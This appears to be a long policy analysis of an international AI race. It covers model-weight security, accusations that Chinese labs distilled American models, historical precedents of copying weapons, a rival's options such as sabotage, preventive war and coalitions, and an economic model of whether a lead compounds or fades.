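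Evidence from 2026 suggests some progress in security but no breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel set of security levels for research methods. They think most leading developers may already take the measures the lower levels require, and could probably start work on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 might require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies may need government help with some of these measures.

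Security Level 5 for model weights is also still a goal. The first version of a detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. It therefore seems safest to assume that a state like China could steal a leading company's weights if it tried hard enough.

Strict security also reduces the lead it protects. If it slows the leader's research by 10%, the leader loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. A theft that wipes out a six-month lead erases five times as much, so security would make up for the slowdown if it prevented one such theft every five years. This comparison slightly overstates the value of security, because the lead comes back within months after a theft of weights alone, while the time lost to slower research doesn't come back.

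### The accusations of distillation

Most of the public accusations in 2026 were about distillation, which doesn't require breaking into a company's systems. The technique itself is ordinary. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Academics also distil companies' models for research. American companies object when competitors do it in breach of their terms of service.

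In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Mahmood reports in written testimony to a House committee that OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek and others the same month. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a June letter to senators, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*).

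On September 8 the NSA, FBI and CISA jointly warned that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs later that week.

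| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, one operation | 151 million | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

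The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February charges, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson, quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

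The ministry's defence doesn't really address the charge, because Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the use of its outputs to train competitors. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence. The agencies' warning makes it harder to dismiss the accusations as commercial rivalry, although it doesn't show how much the copying helped.

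### How much does a copied model gain?

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure, because a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a ten-trillion-token training set.

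Experiments give a better idea of the possible gains:

- **DistilBERT**, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT. Training it took 3% of the computing power.
- **Alpaca**, a Stanford project from 2023, learned to follow instructions from an OpenAI model's answers for about $600. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, contrasts this with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. But Alpaca was itself a modified Llama, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000.
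- **Imitations of ChatGPT** did well with human raters when Gudibande and colleagues tested them in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). On tasks that the copied text didn't cover, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its style more than its knowledge.
- **DeepSeek's own experiment**, in its 2025 paper on R1, gave the same 32-billion-parameter model two kinds of training. Practising on problems by itself, it scored 47% on a hard mathematics contest. After training on R1's answers it scored 73%, against 80% for R1.

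In DeepSeek's experiment, copying closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the self-taught model and R1. The copying used about 800,000 examples, fewer than Anthropic says Moonshot or MiniMax collected. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, and American companies usually hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's, possibly for this reason.

Distillation therefore seems to transfer particular skills well and general ability much less. It also requires a strong model to start from and enough chips to train it. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so export controls limit copying as well as original research. A follower can also use the leader's model to grade answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. Training with those grades could in principle take the follower's model beyond what it had copied.

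By the last section's rough calculation, China's chip shortage should have set it back three to five months a year without outside help, but it didn't. Distillation could have made up at most about that much time, and probably less, because published research and efficient Chinese engineering must also have helped.

Copying also happens fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The follower then has to train and test its own model, so copying alone would leave it weeks or months behind. But it could stay that close for as long as the leader kept releasing models.

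### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

The best-known theft of a military technology is the Soviet theft of the American atomic bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it.

In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) says that without them the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, about two or three years after it tested its copy of the American bomb in 1949. The test of a Soviet design in September 1951 fits the lower part of this range. That bomb was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful, though the physicists had by then learned from building the copy.

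The Soviet lag was 49 months. If spying saved 18 months to three years, the lag would have been about five and a half to seven years without it, so spying shortened the lag by roughly a quarter to two-fifths.

Spying didn't save the Soviet Union more time because the bomb's design wasn't the main obstacle. The Soviets had the essentials of a working design for nearly four years before their test, and spent much of that time finding uranium, building a reactor and producing plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, reportedly thought that uranium oxide captured in Germany had saved about a year, which is not far below the low estimate for all the spying. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the programme, also distrusted the stolen information and used it largely to check his scientists' work, so they repeated much of the research.

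### Copying a battleship and copying a stealth fighter

Modern weapons may be harder to copy than the first atomic bomb. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copiers have an advantage only if they can use what they learn without first building a whole new industry, and if the original maker's knowledge spreads easily. It argues that both conditions held before the First World War, but that weapons have since become too complex for them to hold.

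Their example of easy copying is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade and ignored early intelligence about the new design. It still produced comparable ships within three to five years, helped by steel and chemical companies that already knew how to make good armour and propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate.

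China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went much worse, although it had far more help. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft, hired foreign engineers and bought foreign engines to study. It started work in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still inferior in stealth, engines and probably software. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 still didn't work reliably.

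Gilli and Gilli explain this partly by the number of parts that have to work together. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge of how to combine them is tacit, meaning that experienced people have it but can't fully write it down. Even the original maker can lose it. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

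They were arguing partly against Michael Horowitz, who had suggested that commercial technology would make military technology easier to "loot". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*).

Some of the difference between the two cases may come from where each country started. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, whereas China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet aircraft designs by itself. China may also have wanted an aircraft different from the F-22, in which case the missing features are weak evidence of failed copying. China has also kept improving, and two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight in December 2024. The Chinese case is much better evidence that copying is slow than that it fails in the end.

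### Which precedent does AI resemble?

Neither precedent closely matches the theft of model weights. The stolen copy is exact, and the thief can run it without understanding how the developer made it. Stealing weights is more like stealing finished bombs than stealing a bomb design, except that the thief can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Stealing research methods is more like stealing the design of the atomic bomb. Many of the key ideas are short enough to write down, and chips are the scarce input, as uranium was for the Soviet Union. Chinese companies clearly have the skill to use what they learn. In its report on V4, DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. In skill, China's AI companies are more like Germany's shipyards in 1906 than China's aircraft industry in the 1990s. If the Soviet precedent holds, stolen methods would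 shorten China's lag substantially but not eliminate it, as long as chips remain scarce.

A country that steals a method but lacks the equipment to use it may be able to get the equipment illegally. During the Cold War, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but according to Gilli and Gilli, Soviet machine tools weren't precise enough to make them. The Soviet Union then illegally bought better machines from Toshiba in Japan, with controls from a Norwegian company. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. Smuggled chips could likewise make stolen AI methods much more useful.

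Military systems that use AI are closer to the F-22. Gilli and Gilli expected that countries would have to invest heavily and learn by trial and error to build AI into weapons. A state could therefore lose its lead in models within months but keep its lead in military forces for years. Gilli and Gilli also thought AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in design work. That looks too cautious in 2026, when AI does a growing share of research. If AI can work out what a stolen blueprint leaves out, it may help the copier more than the maker, because the maker already knows the missing details.

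### Would keeping models secret help?

A rival can't distil a model it has no access to. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, a rival could distil only the older ones and might not learn what was possible. Elbaum proposes a mild version of this, in which the Pentagon would get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release.

Suppose a follower relies entirely on copying and stays four months behind the leader's public models. If the leader uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, the follower is ten months behind the best internal model. But if the follower's own research would keep it only seven months behind without copying, the delay raises the lead from four months to seven. The benefit of delaying release depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured well.

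Secrecy costs the company sales and also makes weight theft more valuable. In the same example, a rival that stole the internal model would erase a ten-month lead, rather than a four-month one, in a day. The leader might not notice, since the thief could use the model in secret too. Holding models back therefore reliably lengthens a lead only if the company can also keep a determined state out of its computers.

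## What can a rival slightly behind do to deny the advantage?

A rival can stay safe without catching up with the leader if it can ensure that defeating or disarming it would bring losses the leader would not accept. AI somewhat worse than the leader's may be enough for that. If it isn't, the rival can try to disrupt the leader's project before the lead becomes decisive.

### Is one step ahead ever enough?

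According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who want their country to race to AGI seem to assume that AI at some level of capability will defeat anyone whose AI is even one level below. The two philosophers' own view, that it may take a gap of many levels, is easy to illustrate. Suppose each level multiplies a state's odds of winning a war by 1.5:

| Levels ahead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
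|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 | 438 to 1 | 99.8% |

No single level makes much difference, but a leader 15 levels ahead is almost certain to win.

An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a gap of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, which would leave no state with an advantage. That is a fair reason not to race, but it wouldn't help the rival, which would face the same uncontrolled AI.

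Their other reason for doubt is that quantity may matter more than quality. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Under Lanchester's square law, a rival with twice as many drones can match its opponent even if each drone is a quarter as effective. A slightly inferior AI would rarely make a drone that much worse.

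### Abilities with a threshold

Some military capabilities bring little benefit until they are nearly complete. Submarines that an enemy can almost find are about as safe as submarines it can't find at all, but a slightly better sensor might then expose the whole fleet.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might, for example, create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, locate every mobile missile launcher, or enable a missile defence that stops all retaliation. Any of these could give a state what they call a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for instance, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons.

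Breaking into a command network may also have a threshold, because a long attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An AI that is only modestly better at each step of an attack could be far better at the whole attack. This is a good reason to doubt that small improvements in AI always produce small gains in military power.

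The same arithmetic can help the defender, though. If the defender can reduce the attacker's success at each step from 99% to 95%, the attacker's overall chance falls by more than half. The leader also has limited time to use such an ability. If the rival can find the same weaknesses six months later and needs another three months to fix them, the leader has nine months to prepare and launch its attack.

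### Defending with second-best AI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to live through the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A state that is already behind has even more reason to take these steps.

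The most obvious use for a rival's AI is patching software. Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers of a network, each with two flaws that the leader's AI can find. If the rival's AI finds and fixes 90% of these flaws, each layer has a 19% chance of staying open, and the leader has only a 0.7% chance of finding all three open. If the rival's AI fixes only half of them, the leader's chance rises to 42%. So a rival with a weaker AI can still be safe if it isn't too far behind.

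This example assumes that the rival's AI misses flaws at random. A weaker model might miss the same subtle kind of flaw in every layer. The rival also has to install the fixes, which may be slow on old military systems that it can't easily take offline. But it knows its own network and can disconnect anything it can't secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an AI project might run so many copies of its AI to fix bugs that even a determined state would struggle to break in, but they leave open whether AI will favour attack or defence overall.

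Dispersing and hiding forces also works without the best AI. Suppose a rival has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys, and the leader's AI classifies each correctly 90% of the time. It will identify 90 launchers and mistake 90 decoys for launchers, so the leader has to strike 180 sites, and ten launchers survive. At 99% accuracy, the leader strikes 108 sites and one launcher survives.

A rival with near-frontier AI could test its decoys on its own image-recognition models. It could also use AI to plan unpredictable movements and generate fake radio traffic. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI-generated deception, a "fog of war machine", among the weapons that might undermine deterrence. Such deception seems at least as useful to a defender. An attacker planning a disarming strike needs accurate information about nearly every target, so the defender only has to confuse it about a few.

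In a long war, the rival can also copy the leader's successful tactics. After the leader uses a new drone formation or jamming technique, the rival can study recordings of it and have its AI propose imitations and countermeasures. Inventing a tactic may take better AI than recognising it afterwards. But copying helps only if the rival has enough forces left after the first use to learn from it, so it offers little protection against a single disarming strike.

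On this reasoning, second-best AI is most likely to be enough where partial success will do or where there is time to learn:

| Domain | What the rival has to do | Is slightly worse AI enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Long war with drones | Replace losses and copy tactics | Probably, if it can match the leader's production |
| Network defence | Block one essential step of each attack | Often, if it can install fixes quickly |
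| Hiding mobile missiles | Keep a few from being found | Probably, unless one new sensor sees through every decoy |
| Missile combat at sea | Stop nearly every missile in a salvo | Often not, unless it has more ships |
| Surprise attack on nuclear command | Have working defences before the attack | Uncertain, because it gets no second chance |

### How many warheads would get through?

In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon put the number of Chinese nuclear warheads in the low 600s and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

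Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of stopping each of *N* warheads, either by destroying it before launch or by intercepting it in flight. If the outcomes are independent, *N*(1 − *p*) warheads get through on average, and the chance that none does is *p*^*N*. For 600 warheads:

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | Almost zero |
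| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.98% | 0.12 | 89% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

To have a 90% chance that none of 600 warheads gets through, the attacker needs *p* to be 0.9^(1/600), or about 99.98%. Against 1,000 warheads, it would need about 99.99%. If the attacker were willing to let one warhead through and lose a city, 99.91% would be enough against 600. That allows about five times as many failures but is still an extraordinarily high standard for any military operation.

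An attacker can reach such figures more easily by combining several independent methods. If sabotage, a first strike and missile defence each stopped 94.4% of the remaining warheads, about one warhead in 5,700 would get past all three. This is the strongest argument that broad superiority in AI could succeed where a single new weapon would not.

Surprise would also help the attacker. China is thought to store most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. If only 100 were ready to use, and the attacker could keep the rest from ever reaching their missiles, a 99% chance of stopping each of the 100 would give it a 37% chance of escaping retaliation altogether. The rival could respond by keeping more weapons ready, or by launching them as soon as it detects an attack, though it might then launch on a false warning. If 300 of the 600 were launched before the strike landed, missile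 defences alone would need about a 99.96% chance of stopping each one.

### When weapons fail together

The assumption of independence matters more than any of these percentages. China's missile submarines carry 12 missiles each, so an attacker that sinks one destroys 12 missiles at once. A flaw in the command network could disable hundreds. Compare two attacks on 600 warheads:

| Attack | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
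|---|---|---|
| Stops each warhead independently with 99% probability | 6 | 0.2% |
| Has a 98% chance of stopping all 600 and a 2% chance of stopping only 300 | 6 | 98% |

Two attacks can destroy the same number of warheads on average, yet one almost never disarms the rival while the other almost always does, because it exploits a weakness that many of the warheads share. A leader seeking a disarming strike should therefore look for such a weakness. Calculations that treat each warhead's survival as independent can make retaliation seem much more certain than it is.

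A rival can reduce this danger by diversifying its forces. If silos, submarines and mobile launchers use separate command systems, the leader needs a separate breakthrough for each. If each breakthrough has an 80% chance, the leader has only a 51% chance of achieving all three. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state could also smuggle nuclear weapons into an enemy's cities in advance. That would make missile defence irrelevant, but it would be extremely dangerous.

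The leader also has to trust its own estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the estimate rests on a false assumption, such as that the rival has no backup network, the chance of complete success can't be much above 90%. Shared failures also make a failed strike disastrous. In the second attack above, the one case in 50 that goes wrong leaves the leader facing 300 warheads rather than six. So although shared failures make a disarming strike more feasible, a cautious leader might still not attempt it.

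### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A rival that doubts its defences can act before the leader gains the advantage. In a paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them. Their term for this is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, although MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation.

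They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on developers' communications, staff and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Covert sabotage might be hard to recognise, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre built underground to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, but recommend making it more stable by agreeing on inspections, stating clearly what would provoke sabotage and putting data centres far from cities.

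The RAND analyst Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Racing looks better on this comparison. If sabotage works 70% of the time, a state that continues has a 30% chance of keeping its project, while one that stops has no chance.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can be useful even if the leader keeps going, because the leader would have to spend resources on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. More simply, a rival that can stop or delay the leader doesn't need to deter it.

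Sabotage may need to delay the leader only briefly. A rival six months behind would erase the lead by setting the leader back six months, as long as the rival's own project continued undisturbed. If the leader retaliated and did equal damage, the lead would still be six months. Sabotage therefore works best for a rival whose own project is hard to attack, or one with no project to lose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could work for long. Better algorithms and chips would eventually reduce the need for large data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. They also note that states have carried out few severe, precisely targeted cyberattacks, even in wartime. If AI made projects resistant to hacking, a rival would be left with threatening missile strikes, which is much more dangerous against a nuclear power.

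### Would the rival notice in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's main weakness is that states can't observe one another's progress well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1, which needed less infrastructure than comparable American models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might also come in bursts, and an intelligence service would have to watch many laboratories at once.

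A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also fail to notice a Chinese breakthrough in algorithms until it was too late. Closer spying would reduce both risks, but the spies could also steal the research, so the other side would have good reason to keep them out.

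Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, not just for MAIM. They want the trigger for sabotage to be fully autonomous AI research by many AI systems. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years.

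Within months, a rival might notice that the leader has accelerated but not learn by how much. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only roughly, even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign intelligence service would have less help. A tenfold acceleration would be easier to measure, but by then the leader's AI might also be much better at keeping spies out.

Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that governments will have the foresight to act aggressively against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely prepare operations against foreign technology. That makes preparation likely, but a political leader would still have to approve the attack.

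### Preventive war

War is the most drastic way to stop a lead from becoming decisive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start one. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the other side's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so either would be risking its own destruction to stop something that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a preventive attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

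Whether the rival should attack depends on how likely it thinks domination is if it waits. Suppose it considers domination twice as bad as the war, and gives an attack a 60% chance of preventing it. It gains from attacking only if it puts the chance of domination above 1/(2 × 0.6), or 83%. If it expects nuclear retaliation to be as bad as domination, this attack isn't worthwhile even if domination is otherwise certain.

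Analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that even a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models. Taiwan adds another danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

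### Coalitions against the leader

States that can't match the leader alone might do so together. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes that a coalition enforce shared safety and security standards. The coalition could cut off a violator's chip supply, impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, threaten military action. Brundage distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the standards would be public and the violator would know what to expect, a justification that would not apply to a coalition acting only out of fear of the leader.

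How much a coalition could do depends on which country leads. By the Federal Reserve's 2025 figures, all other countries combined, including China, have about a third as much high-end AI computing power as the United States. If China took the lead, a coalition of all other countries would have about six times as much as China.

Counting chips understates what the coalition could do to the United States, because the American chip supply depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If their governments joined, they could withhold new chips and the machines that make them. But these countries depend on American protection or trade, so they would be hard to recruit.

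The leader can also try to divide its opponents. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects that once the United States is clearly going to win, it will offer China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits. Any country that accepted would weaken the coalition. A coalition also takes time to form and agree on action, and a leader months ahead might gain a decisive advantage before then. The coalition would have a much better chance if the rules, inspections and penalties already existed when the lead appeared.

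### When nobody knows how large the lead is

All these choices depend on a lead that neither side can measure well. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side might therefore enter a war expecting to win. One side might not know the other had already broken into its networks. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to use its weapons in a crisis. A weaker state might hand launch decisions to automated systems, for which the Soviet "dead hand" is a precedent.

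Uncertainty can also keep the follower from attacking. As Patell and Guest observe, the follower might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the follower's survival. If the follower gives each claim a 95% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, the combined probability is 86%. That is just above the 83% at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. If the United States persuaded the follower to lower only the last estimate to 85%, the combined probability would fall to 77%, and the follower would wait.

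Even so, promises are hard to believe, because an aggressive leader would make the same promises as a peaceful one until it was strong enough to break them. Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make betrayal costly or difficult:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked, that country could seize or destroy them.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. These would have to make up much of its arsenal, and rivals would need to check that they couldn't be altered or deceived.
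- An automatic mechanism could cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike.

Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. But the measures wouldn't have to last forever. If the follower expects to catch up in two years, it needs to feel safe for only those two years. Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a related proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommending mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

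The leader's uncertainty may protect the rival more reliably than a promise. The leader can't be sure that it has found every submarine or that its way into a command network still works. It also can't easily make threats based on a secret way to disable the rival's weapons. The rival may not believe the threat unless the leader reveals the method, but revealing it would let the rival start fixing the weakness.

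## When do economic models find that a lead compounds, and when does it fade?

A rival that can prevent a quick victory gains time, but time helps it only if the lead is shrinking. If the lead is growing, defences that were good enough at first may eventually fail. Economists have begun to model when a lead in AI would grow and when it would fade. They measure the lead in income or output rather than military strength, so their models are most useful for showing which assumptions make a lead last.

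### RAND's two-bloc model

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Sytsma (2026), presents the most explicit of these models, in which one of two blocs has a head start in AGI. It defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that compounds until the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies. The term covers only resources and leaves open whether the leader could or would coerce anyone.

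Sytsma assumes that AGI can do any job a person can, so a bloc can add labour by running more AI. (Dropping this assumption changes how quickly gaps open but doesn't rule out a decisive advantage.) Three gaps separate the blocs:

- *x*, the technology gap: how productive each unit of labour is, human or AI.
- *z*, the deployment gap: how much labour AI adds across the economy.
- *h*, the hardware gap: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.

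Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.69 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. The gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z* − *τ* × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if any)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

The first term in each equation is the leader's temporary head start. In the first equation, a bloc learns how to improve AI by running it at scale. In the second, better AI is easier to deploy, but a hardware shortage limits deployment. In the third, a richer bloc builds more hardware, and *y* is the income gap. If hardware is plentiful and investment quickly follows productivity, *y* = *x* + *z*, so a twofold lead in both technology and deployment gives a fourfold lead in income.

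| Symbol | Meaning | Range that Sytsma uses |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*₁ | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or grows (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*₂ | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*₃ | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
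| *μ* | Effect of higher income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How tightly scarce hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

### Three ways for a lead to grow

Once the head start ends, the lead can keep growing by any of three routes.

The most obvious is automated AI research, which makes technology self-reinforcing. In the equations, this means that *λ*₁ is positive.

A second route works even if technology gaps shrink by themselves. Deploying AI improves it, which makes it easier to deploy. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It overpowers the forces that close the gaps if

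*βρ* > *λ*₁*λ*₂

Suppose both gaps would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year without the flywheel, and the leader begins with a twofold lead in each. If hardware is plentiful, the income gap develops like this:

| *β* and *ρ* | Income gap at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 43 times | 28,000 times |

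A small difference in the strength of the feedback therefore determines whether the lead nearly disappears or becomes enormous. The figure of 28,000 isn't a realistic forecast, because the equations put no limit on how large the lead can grow. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

In practice, a bloc that deploys AI this quickly would run short of hardware. That opens the third route, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. The condition is

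*βμ* > *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*)

If technology and hardware gaps both shrink at 0.2 a year, a *μ* of 0.1 requires *β* to be above 0.2, and a *μ* of 0.05 requires it to be above 0.6. With a *μ* of 0.01, *β* would have to be 3.8, far outside Sytsma's range. The top value of *μ*, 0.1, represents something like a wartime mobilisation, with a tenth of national income going into AI infrastructure each year. Worldwide spending on cloud computing was about 0.4% of global output in late 2025, and this route seems to need far more investment than that unless hardware and technology gaps close slowly.

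Slow investment in other machinery and buildings delays the income gap, but it can't turn a growing technology gap into a shrinking one if hardware is plentiful.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the values at random and following each run for 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment in ordinary capital was either fast or slow.

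| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold income gap by year 20, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge however long the head start is, because in the equations the head start determines the size of the initial gaps, while the feedbacks determine whether those gaps grow. A longer head start mainly makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years.

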